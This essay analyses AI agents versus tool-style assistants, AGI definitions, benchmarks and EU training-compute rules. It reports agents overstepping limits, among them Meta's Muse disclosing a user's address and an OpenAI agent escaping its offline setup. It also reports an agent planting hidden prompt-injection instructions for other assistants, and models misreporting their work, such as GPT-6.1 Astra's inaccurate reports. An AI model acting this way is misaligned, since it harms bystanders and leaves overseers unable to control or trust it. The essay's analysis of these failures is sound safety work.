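Some failures, most clearly irreversible actions, can't happen in a conversation unless a person carries them out. TechSpot reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger there. Unlike the AISI incident, this involved a product in ordinary use. The user could change the agent's settings afterwards, but the stranger would still know the address.

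An agent can also keep acting while people work out what is happening, whereas a chat assistant that gives a worrying answer has already stopped by the time anyone reads it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

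Agents are also exposed to instructions from people they don't work for. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that an AI system will follow them when it reads the text. Suppose one of the bookkeeper's invoices contained an instruction in white type for any AI to send the ledger to an outside address. A chat assistant without tools might give a confused answer, but an agent with access to email could send the ledger. The invoice agent couldn't send it as long as its harness gave it no way to send anything, so the danger depends on permissions as well as on the model. In the AISI incident, an agent itself planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's coding assistants to read them.

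The people harmed may never have used an AI system. The maintainer in the AISI incident had not signed up for a test or accepted any terms of service. Chatbots can also harm outsiders, for instance by helping a user write a defamatory article, but the user then decides whether to publish it. An agent can contact the outsider directly, and it can leave things behind for other agents. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left.

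False reports are a less clear case, since chatbots often make false statements too. But a user can check a chatbot's claim about French history in a reference book, while an agent's report of its overnight work may be the only account the user has unless they read the logs. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed to report its actions accurately, it weakened the check people need most once they stop watching each step.

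### Are these old faults with larger consequences?

Someone who regards agents as better assistants could accept all this and still say that the faults are old, since chatbots also invent facts and argue their way to convenient conclusions. After investigating several other incidents with Claude models, Anthropic named two recurring faults. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models. On this view, tools let old faults do more damage.

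The work of Kutasov and colleagues supports this reply. They trace the blackmail to a gap in what the safety training covered, which is a familiar sort of problem. In their tests, they largely closed the gap by training on better conversations, which contained 3 million tokens of good advice. This would probably not have worked if the fault were of an entirely new kind.

AISI's replays are harder to explain this way. A simulator supplied the results, so the models' actions had no consequences, yet the models still acted differently from how they answered. But chatbots can also act against what they say. A chatbot can explain why flattery is bad and then flatter the user in its next message. A cleaner comparison would give a model the same dilemma twice, once as a request for advice and once as a job to do, and count the bad choices in each.

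Even if these faults are old and the old explanation for them still fits agents, tests made for conversation can miss them. Once its summary contained enough evidence, Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack that it then went on to make, so it would have passed a test made up only of questions. OpenAI now builds some of its alignment tests after training, to see whether good behaviour extends to new situations. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

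It is less clear whether better training will remove the faults. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 therefore probably had the improved training, but it still targeted a stranger. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem, or the newer model may be better at recognising tests.

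## Can a capable system be kept as a tool?

If the worst failures can happen only when a system acts, one remedy is to have it just compute answers and leave any action to people. In 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small group working on safe superhuman AI, for neglecting this option. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument.

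### Karnofsky's distinction

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust or ignore. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the result to a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives.

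Karnofsky expected tools to be much safer than agents, partly because a person sees the plan first. *Tools versus agents*, another forum post, describes an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, killing everybody or curing all diseases. If it is a tool, a person can reject the first plan before anything happens. Karnofsky also thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions are only to calculate and display results, though it might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first.

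Karnofsky expected tools to be sufficient because almost all the software he knew ran as a tool or could easily do so. If choosing an action and executing it are separate steps, programmers can leave out the second. A tool that needed more data could report what to collect and why. He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that security measures would be needed to stop them, since anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of how to build agents safely.

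### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying a result is harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If a program names a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may have to take the answer on faith because they can't confirm that the protein folds as predicted.

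A designer could require the answers to be understandable, but the program would then have to model its reader and choose explanations by their effect on that reader. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only gives an answer, but it chooses that answer for what it will bring about, and tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable. The patient ends their life in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost.

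Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars' stability control systems correct skids without first getting the user's approval. People notice the small part of software that communicates with them and overlook the rest.

The first chat assistants supported Karnofsky on one important point, because they could do a wide range of tasks without acting on anything. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from when models were still "extremely non-agentic", judged both sides fairly wrong, because models were more general than the tool camp had expected but much less like agents than the other side had expected. The agents built since then have weakened the case against the other side. Karnofsky's two steps can still be separated, though, because a developer can remove the software that carries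 out the model's tool calls.

His claim about deception has held up less well. He pictured a program that displays its own scores, but a language model's explanation is just more generated text. Developers also trained chat assistants on which replies people preferred. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that this rewards a reply for its effect on the person judging it, and they give flattery as an example of misalignment. Flattery is a mild form of the problem Yudkowsky described, and it can occur in an assistant that has no access to tools.

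### Why tools might lose to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that people could build tools, but argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat them in two ways. The first is economic. As the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step, often one done by a person, takes up more of the total time.

Suppose a person spends 50 minutes checking an agent's tool calls. If the agent's work also takes 50 minutes, removing the checks halves the total time. If a better model does the work in five minutes, removing the checks cuts the total from 55 minutes to five. As models get faster, human checks take up a larger share of the total time.

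The person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Branwen's second argument is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and computing. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, and each measurement shows only whether the cut-off is above or below the point measured. If the points are random, finding the cut-off to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 measurements. A program that chooses each point after seeing the last result can halve the remaining interval every time, so it needs seven. To find the cut-off to within 0.001, random points take roughly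 1,000 measurements and chosen points roughly ten.

Branwen applies the same reasoning to which parts of an input a network examines, how long it works on a problem and which examples it trains on. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it to positions that the human games did not contain. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act wherever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

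The economic argument has predicted products well, as ChatGPT's move to agents shows. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, acknowledges that most leading companies are still pursuing agents under pressure for quick profits and lower costs. But people are still involved. The Dot that prepared a forgotten invoice waited for approval before sending it, and Branwen himself expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow or stop some uses of agents.

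The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. The chat models of 2022 gained most of their general ability by predicting text that people had selected, so a system can become quite capable without choosing what to learn from. Training on tasks has since let models learn from their own attempts, much as Branwen expected, though studies disagree about how much this adds to their abilities.

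Most of the actions in his second argument also have no effect outside the computer. For example, a network can decide how long to work on a calculation without having access to email. And if an agent can match a tool by declining to act, a company can train a model by letting it act, then offer it in a chat window without any tools.

### What the job needs and what competition adds

Some jobs do require contact with the world. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where software can easily check a candidate solution. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved results in those fields on problems that had been open for decades. A biomedical experiment is slow and expensive and settles only part of a question, so an AI system has to revise its hypotheses as results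 arrive over days or months. But scientists still choose which experiments to pursue in Zitnik's proposal, so the AI doesn't need the authority to start experiments in order to use their results.

The next table separates what various jobs require from the other reasons for leaving a person out. The entries are judgments.

| Job | What the job requires | Other reasons to leave a person out |
|---|---|---|
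| Finding an error in a ledger | Reading files and running calculations | It saves time |
| Sending a routine invoice | Access to email, for a person or a program | It saves time |
| Testing a possible drug | Experiments whose results come back | Cost, and rivals who move faster |
| High-frequency trading | Decisions faster than any person can make | None needed |
| Correcting a car's skid | Decisions faster than any person can make | None needed |

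The last two jobs have to be done quickly for different reasons. No rule can slow down a skid, but trading has to be that fast only because other traders are, so people could do the job again if a rule slowed every trader equally.

Most office work has no such deadline. An invoice can usually wait until morning, so if an agent sends it without approval, the reason is cost or convenience. For most of what office agents do, they have a technical need to read files and see results, but they act without asking because of competition and ordinary impatience.

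### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, and rejected the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. Shah's (2019) summary of the idea, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples. On this view, services could automate AI research before anybody built a single general agent. Drexler allows for agents, but *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as calling them "a class of service-providing products" and denying that progress depends on them.

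Four years later, in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That difference makes his proposal less safe. A system that has learned only to translate can't trade shares, whatever permissions it has, but a general language model can attempt both, so its limits have to come from the harness.

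The bookkeeper's invoice agent is still a service in Drexler's sense, because it has one job, read-only access and a clear end. A Dot that looks for its own work fits that description much less well. The same model could run either one.

### A model without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building the limit into the model itself. They call their design Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries only to understand the world. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a range of possible actions and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only report probabilities and would have no preferences about outcomes.

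One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data. Another would take a question and a possible answer, and average over the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Scientists could use the system for research. It could also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues develops the predictor's training in more detail. When an author writes that X is true, the training data record that the author made the claim and treat the truth of X as a separate question. This is meant to let the predictor explain human goals and lies without imitating them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The paper's main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

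probability ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. These arguments are about a design, and the paper has no finished method for preparing the data. The result also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

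Practical work on Scientist AI is at an early stage. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had about 40 staff and had not decided what its product would be. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, and that they will first be used to check the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini. Nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as the models it is meant to check.

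The proposal, or at least Bengio's description of it, has also moved closer to agents. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained this better. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate, auditable code would run searches and use tools, and a guardrail would withhold answers it classified as too risky. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the surrounding software proposes installing a patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

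Critics doubt that the system would stay free of goals. A comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its model of the world and reality could work like persistent goals. The 2026 paper answers that training does not support such a pattern, and that the system must state the reasoning behind its slower predictions in ordinary language so people can inspect it. But the paper concedes that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

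*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the system could give a list of steps that includes building an agent. The answer might be honest, but following it would be dangerous.

### When a person simply carries out the plan

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument made the same point with a joke about a tool that works out how to bring about peace on earth, then displays "press Enter for achieving peace". It is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because a person has to press the key.

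Suppose a chat assistant writes programs to correct a bookkeeper's ledger. The bookkeeper could read each program before running it, run it unread, or set up a script that runs whatever the assistant writes. The first two count as using a tool and the third as using an agent, although the assistant produces the same text in all three cases. If ten programs in 10,000 would damage the ledger, a bookkeeper who reads them carefully might catch nine. Running them unread would let all ten through, as the script would, so running the programs by hand protects the ledger only if the bookkeeper reads them first.

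A script that runs one finished plan is not yet a full agent, because the plan can't change when something unexpected happens. It becomes an agent loop if it also sends each result back to the assistant and runs the next version of the plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

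In Karnofsky's sense, "tool" describes a way of using a model. Scientist AI is an attempt to make it describe a kind of model as well. If the attempt succeeds, a predictor with no stake in the outcome should be safer than a model trained to finish jobs, even inside the same harness. But neither kind of model can guarantee that people will keep using it as a tool. A capable system can remain a tool for most work, though the work will take longer, as long as someone keeps execution out of the harness or keeps reading the plans. Karnofsky's answer to the race between rivals already implied that this depends on people, since it relied on security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

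## When does a system count as general?

A system that leaves execution to a person is less autonomous, but it can still handle just as wide a range of subjects. A program that trades shares can run all day without anyone's approval, yet it is narrow because it is useless for everything else. ChatGPT in 2022 was general enough to discuss contract law, soup recipes and Python code, but it did nothing until someone typed a message.

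Debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, often mix generality and autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A chat assistant that could answer any question, but always waited to be asked, would not meet that definition, though it might meet one that leaves out autonomy.

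### Skill, ability and economic value

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that classify systems by both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it "reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In its adapted version of their table, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

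| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled adult, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

This scale also covers narrow systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that AlphaGo counts as virtuoso narrow AI, while the general systems of around 2024 reached only the emerging level.

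A system's level depends heavily on the list of tasks. Suppose that, on a list of 100 tasks, a system beats 99% of skilled adults on 40, falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles on 20, and is below the median on the other 40. It counts as a competent AGI because it reaches the median on 60 tasks, which is most of the list. It doesn't count as an expert AGI because it reaches the 90th percentile on only 40. If the examiner adds 20 tasks that the system does badly, it is competent on only half the list and drops a level, even though the system hasn't changed.

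Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. Another model might have ranked first if RoboDojo had included a couple more precision tasks.

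Researchers also lack the human results they need to work out a system's percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which follows up the levels with a list of mental abilities to test, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking or reliably compare systems with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test divides intelligence into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested psychological model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI.

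| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

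GPT-5 scored 57%, more than twice GPT-4's total, but its score for storing long-term memories was still zero. A model could reach 90% without being able to store any new memories if it got full marks on everything else. Some scoring methods penalise such gaps. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) mentions one that lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%. A geometric mean would lower it to zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together and one of them is zero.

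Tests of economic value measure finished work rather than mental abilities. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare each result with what a paid professional produced. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate was 2.5% when the index came out and has since risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Part of the gain may come from the better harnesses used with the newer models.

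### Claude Fable 5.2 under two definitions

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is far better than an unskilled adult at most mental work, so it counts as an emerging AGI, Level 1 on Morris and colleagues' scale. Whether it reaches Level 2 is harder to judge.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick uses a definition close to level 2: an AI as good as most experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on computers. He gave Fable a tiny keyboard that he could find no public instructions for. From one prompt, it worked out how to control the keyboard's lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects are getting money. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the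 first issues. Mollick concludes that Fable "almost" meets the definition, and calls it a "jagged" AGI because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the criteria they would use for a colleague, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 trial covered six models and 11 tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

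*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November averages of about 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

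A score of 82% therefore doesn't mean that Epoch can automate 82% of the work. The missing points may also be the hardest to earn. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

But Epoch's standard is probably stricter than Morris and colleagues' second level. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but still fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees. A contractor who does this for a living is a skilled adult, so they may be competent at that task in Morris and colleagues' sense. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and removing tasks that models can do makes a result of "none" more likely.

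Fable 5.2 does much worse on economic value. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested it on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. It scored 16.4%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 19.3%.

| Definition | Evidence on Fable 5.2 | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Broad skill well above an unskilled adult's | Yes |
| Competent AGI | "Almost", according to Mollick; about 82% of Epoch's criteria | Close, and open to dispute |
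| Better than people at most economically valuable work | 16.4% on GDPx | No |

GDPx probably makes the last answer look more decisive than it is. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact, and left out others, such as government and real estate. They criticise rival tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Choosing by expected impact is a sensible way to compare the best models, but testing a definition that refers to "most" valuable work requires a sample of the whole economy. Safety filters also lowered the scores in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

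The gap between definitions is even wider for GPT-5. The same reader comments that it scored 57% on the ten abilities but had an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A test of abilities scores each skill separately, while a client needs a project in which all of them worked. The reader adds that 45.6% of the freelance failures were below professional quality and another 35.7% were incomplete or had unusable files.

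*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another ambiguity in the test of ten abilities, which is whether a system can pass by performing well only in response to prompts. If it can, a chat assistant could count as an AGI without ever starting or finishing a job by itself.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that current models already have general intelligence. This is easiest to defend if "general" means what it means for people. Nobody does every kind of mental work well, and most of us would still call someone with severe amnesia intelligent, even though they may be unable to store new memories.

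However, human abilities tend to be much more strongly correlated than a model's. A person who can design a working game controller from scratch can usually tell a cluttered chart from a clean one. We can infer less about a model's other abilities from its excellence at one task, which is a good reason to want evidence of breadth before calling it general. The amnesia example also supports doubts about whether models are general, because a person who could store no new memories would struggle in most jobs.

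When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the evidence and the objections. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9%. It beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions as people did. The president of the foundation behind the test called this a "meaningful step change".

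But Astra got that score in OpenAI's own harness, and it scored 62.7% in the test's standard harness. The score that best supports Brockman's claim about the model is therefore a score for the model in a particular harness. The foundation also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

A more practical position is that an agent is general enough once it can work on a long, unfamiliar job until it solves it. On this view, uneven abilities don't matter much, because an agent can look up what it doesn't know and recover from its mistakes. Mollick's keyboard is a good example, since Fable worked out the controls without instructions by reading the code of two apps.

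Epoch's trial is the best evidence against this position. Its tasks also required models to gather context and use tools, and the models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming, than at work that needed judgement. Persistence helps an agent recover from a mistake it detects, but it did not help GPT-6 Astra when the model mistook its own faulty experiment for a discovery.

### Do notes count as learning?

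The third position is that models still don't learn from experience in a lasting way. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week will often avoid it in the second. An agent's weights stay the same, so it can use what it learned on Monday again on Tuesday only if that was saved in a file.

In July 2026, Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded from the first results that models struggle to do so. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so these results may understate what the newest models can do. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 is only partial evidence that it improves with experience, because learning a puzzle's rules during a session is different from being better at a job a month later.

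People who think notes are enough can point to a test that depends on them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine language models control of a simulated robot. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, each in a new scene. Artificial Analysis then kept only the files the model had written, including notes, code and descriptions of skills. The model then made ten scored attempts, starting each afresh with a copy of those files, in a scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

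Experience from practice can improve a model's later attempts without changing its weights, which is a form of lasting learning. The final scores reflect both what the model learned in practice and what it could already do, so they aren't enough to determine how well the method works.

The dispute is partly about what can be stored in a file. A note can record that a certain grip keeps failing, and saved code can repeat a movement that worked. Taste and judgement are harder to write down. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still crowded too much information into one graph. An employee might also have needed several rounds of criticism to learn the style, but would not normally need a written record of every round.

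Models can also improve at a task without learning from their own attempts. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. If that improvement came from new releases, users had to wait for the companies to train them. An agent that learned on the job could improve at work that only one customer does, which no company would bother to include in training.

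### Robots and proteins

Two recent experiments tested language models on work far from text. In one, by Artificial Analysis, models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, finding a checkmate and making the move, watering plants, and loading a dishwasher. Each task was scored out of 100, with credit for partial progress.

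| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded completely in 61 of its 100 attempts. It was perfect on four of the ten tasks, which were the piano, the abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without disturbing packages. Every other model was also perfect on the walking task. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded completely in 21 of 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts.

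Grasping was a common problem. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been warned that it was fragile.

The models relied on a separate controller to keep the robot balanced. In its own robot experiments, Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller already trained for movement. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with real robot arms in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright. New control software let the model adjust speeds and send several commands at once, which raised its successes from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 and cut the median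 time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

In OpenAI's biology experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the new proteins' shapes. A specialised model then proposed sequences of chemical building blocks that would produce those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

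Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 candidate proteins (10.9%) attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Every target had at least one success, but two of the five accounted for 26 of the 35. In another experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed the sequences itself for three shapes that had never existed before, and 14 of 107 proteins attached.

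RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had higher success rates in its original study, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them. In a computer test of 30 design problems, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Predicting a protein's complete structure remains a clear weakness.

Some scientists suspect the models are partly reproducing proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI has some evidence against this. For one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. In the same article, Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, says important steps still need specialised systems.

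The most general feature of the result may be how easily researchers could change the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that specialised models accept only certain kinds of input and often need new software or training for anything else. With GPT-6.2, the researchers could rewrite the prompt to switch from designing a protein to predicting how a drug-like molecule would attach to one.

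### A threshold or a wider range?

These results look more like a widening range of abilities than the crossing of a threshold for generality. GPT-6.2 Astra could design proteins and play a toy piano, but it couldn't load a washing machine or meet Epoch's standard on any task. Its gains over GPT-6 Astra were also uneven, since it scored 25 points more on the robot test but both averaged 65% in Epoch's trials. If a system became general at a single point, we might expect its weaknesses to shrink together.

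Each task still has its own threshold for delegation. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, for example, and Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models reach 100% of the criteria. But a wide range of tasks may not be enough to change the whole economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general-purpose technology also has to keep improving, spread through most industries and lead to further inventions.

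Generality also does little to separate agents from chat assistants, since the same model, with the same knowledge, can serve as either.

The ability to learn lasting skills after release is the best candidate for a real threshold. At present, a system's range grows mainly when a company releases a new model or somebody improves the harness. If an agent could learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as an employee does, its range would depend on where it had worked, and a test at release would no longer show what it could do.

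## When do laws and safety policies treat an updated system as a new one?

Lawmakers and AI companies have to decide when an update is large enough to require a new report or new safety tests. Some of their rules depend on the computing power used in training, and others on what the system can do, what it is for or whose authority it acts on. A company that turns a chat assistant into an agent by adding a harness, without changing the model's weights, will therefore trigger only some of these rules.

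### One model from its first training run

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. For models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. A model that can produce language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, so its provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

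The Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large training run onward, whatever the same company later does to it, including further training after release. On this reading, a company could spend months training a chat model to work as an agent and still have the same model.

The company would still have to consider the agent's risks. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. Because this duty never stops, the Commission doesn't need to say when a provider's own model has become a new one.

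EU rules need to say when a model counts as new if another company modifies it, because that company may take on a provider's duties. It does so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the European Commission uses a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

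### The one-third rule, worked through

For many language models, training compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company would have to use more than a third of that, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to become a provider.

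The table shows three things that company might do with the model.

| Modification | Extra training compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Add tools, permissions and an agent loop | 0 | 0% |
| Train it on a million agent runs of 10,000 tokens each | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07% |
| Train it on 6 trillion tokens of legal texts, without adding tools | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% |

Running an agent uses computing power but doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't count as training. Even the training on a million agent runs would have to be 500 times larger to reach the threshold. The company that adds legal texts does cross the threshold, although its product still only answers questions.

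If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original training took 10²⁷ FLOP, this is a hundredth of the limit that would apply if the developer had published the figure. Whether a modifier becomes a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer discloses.

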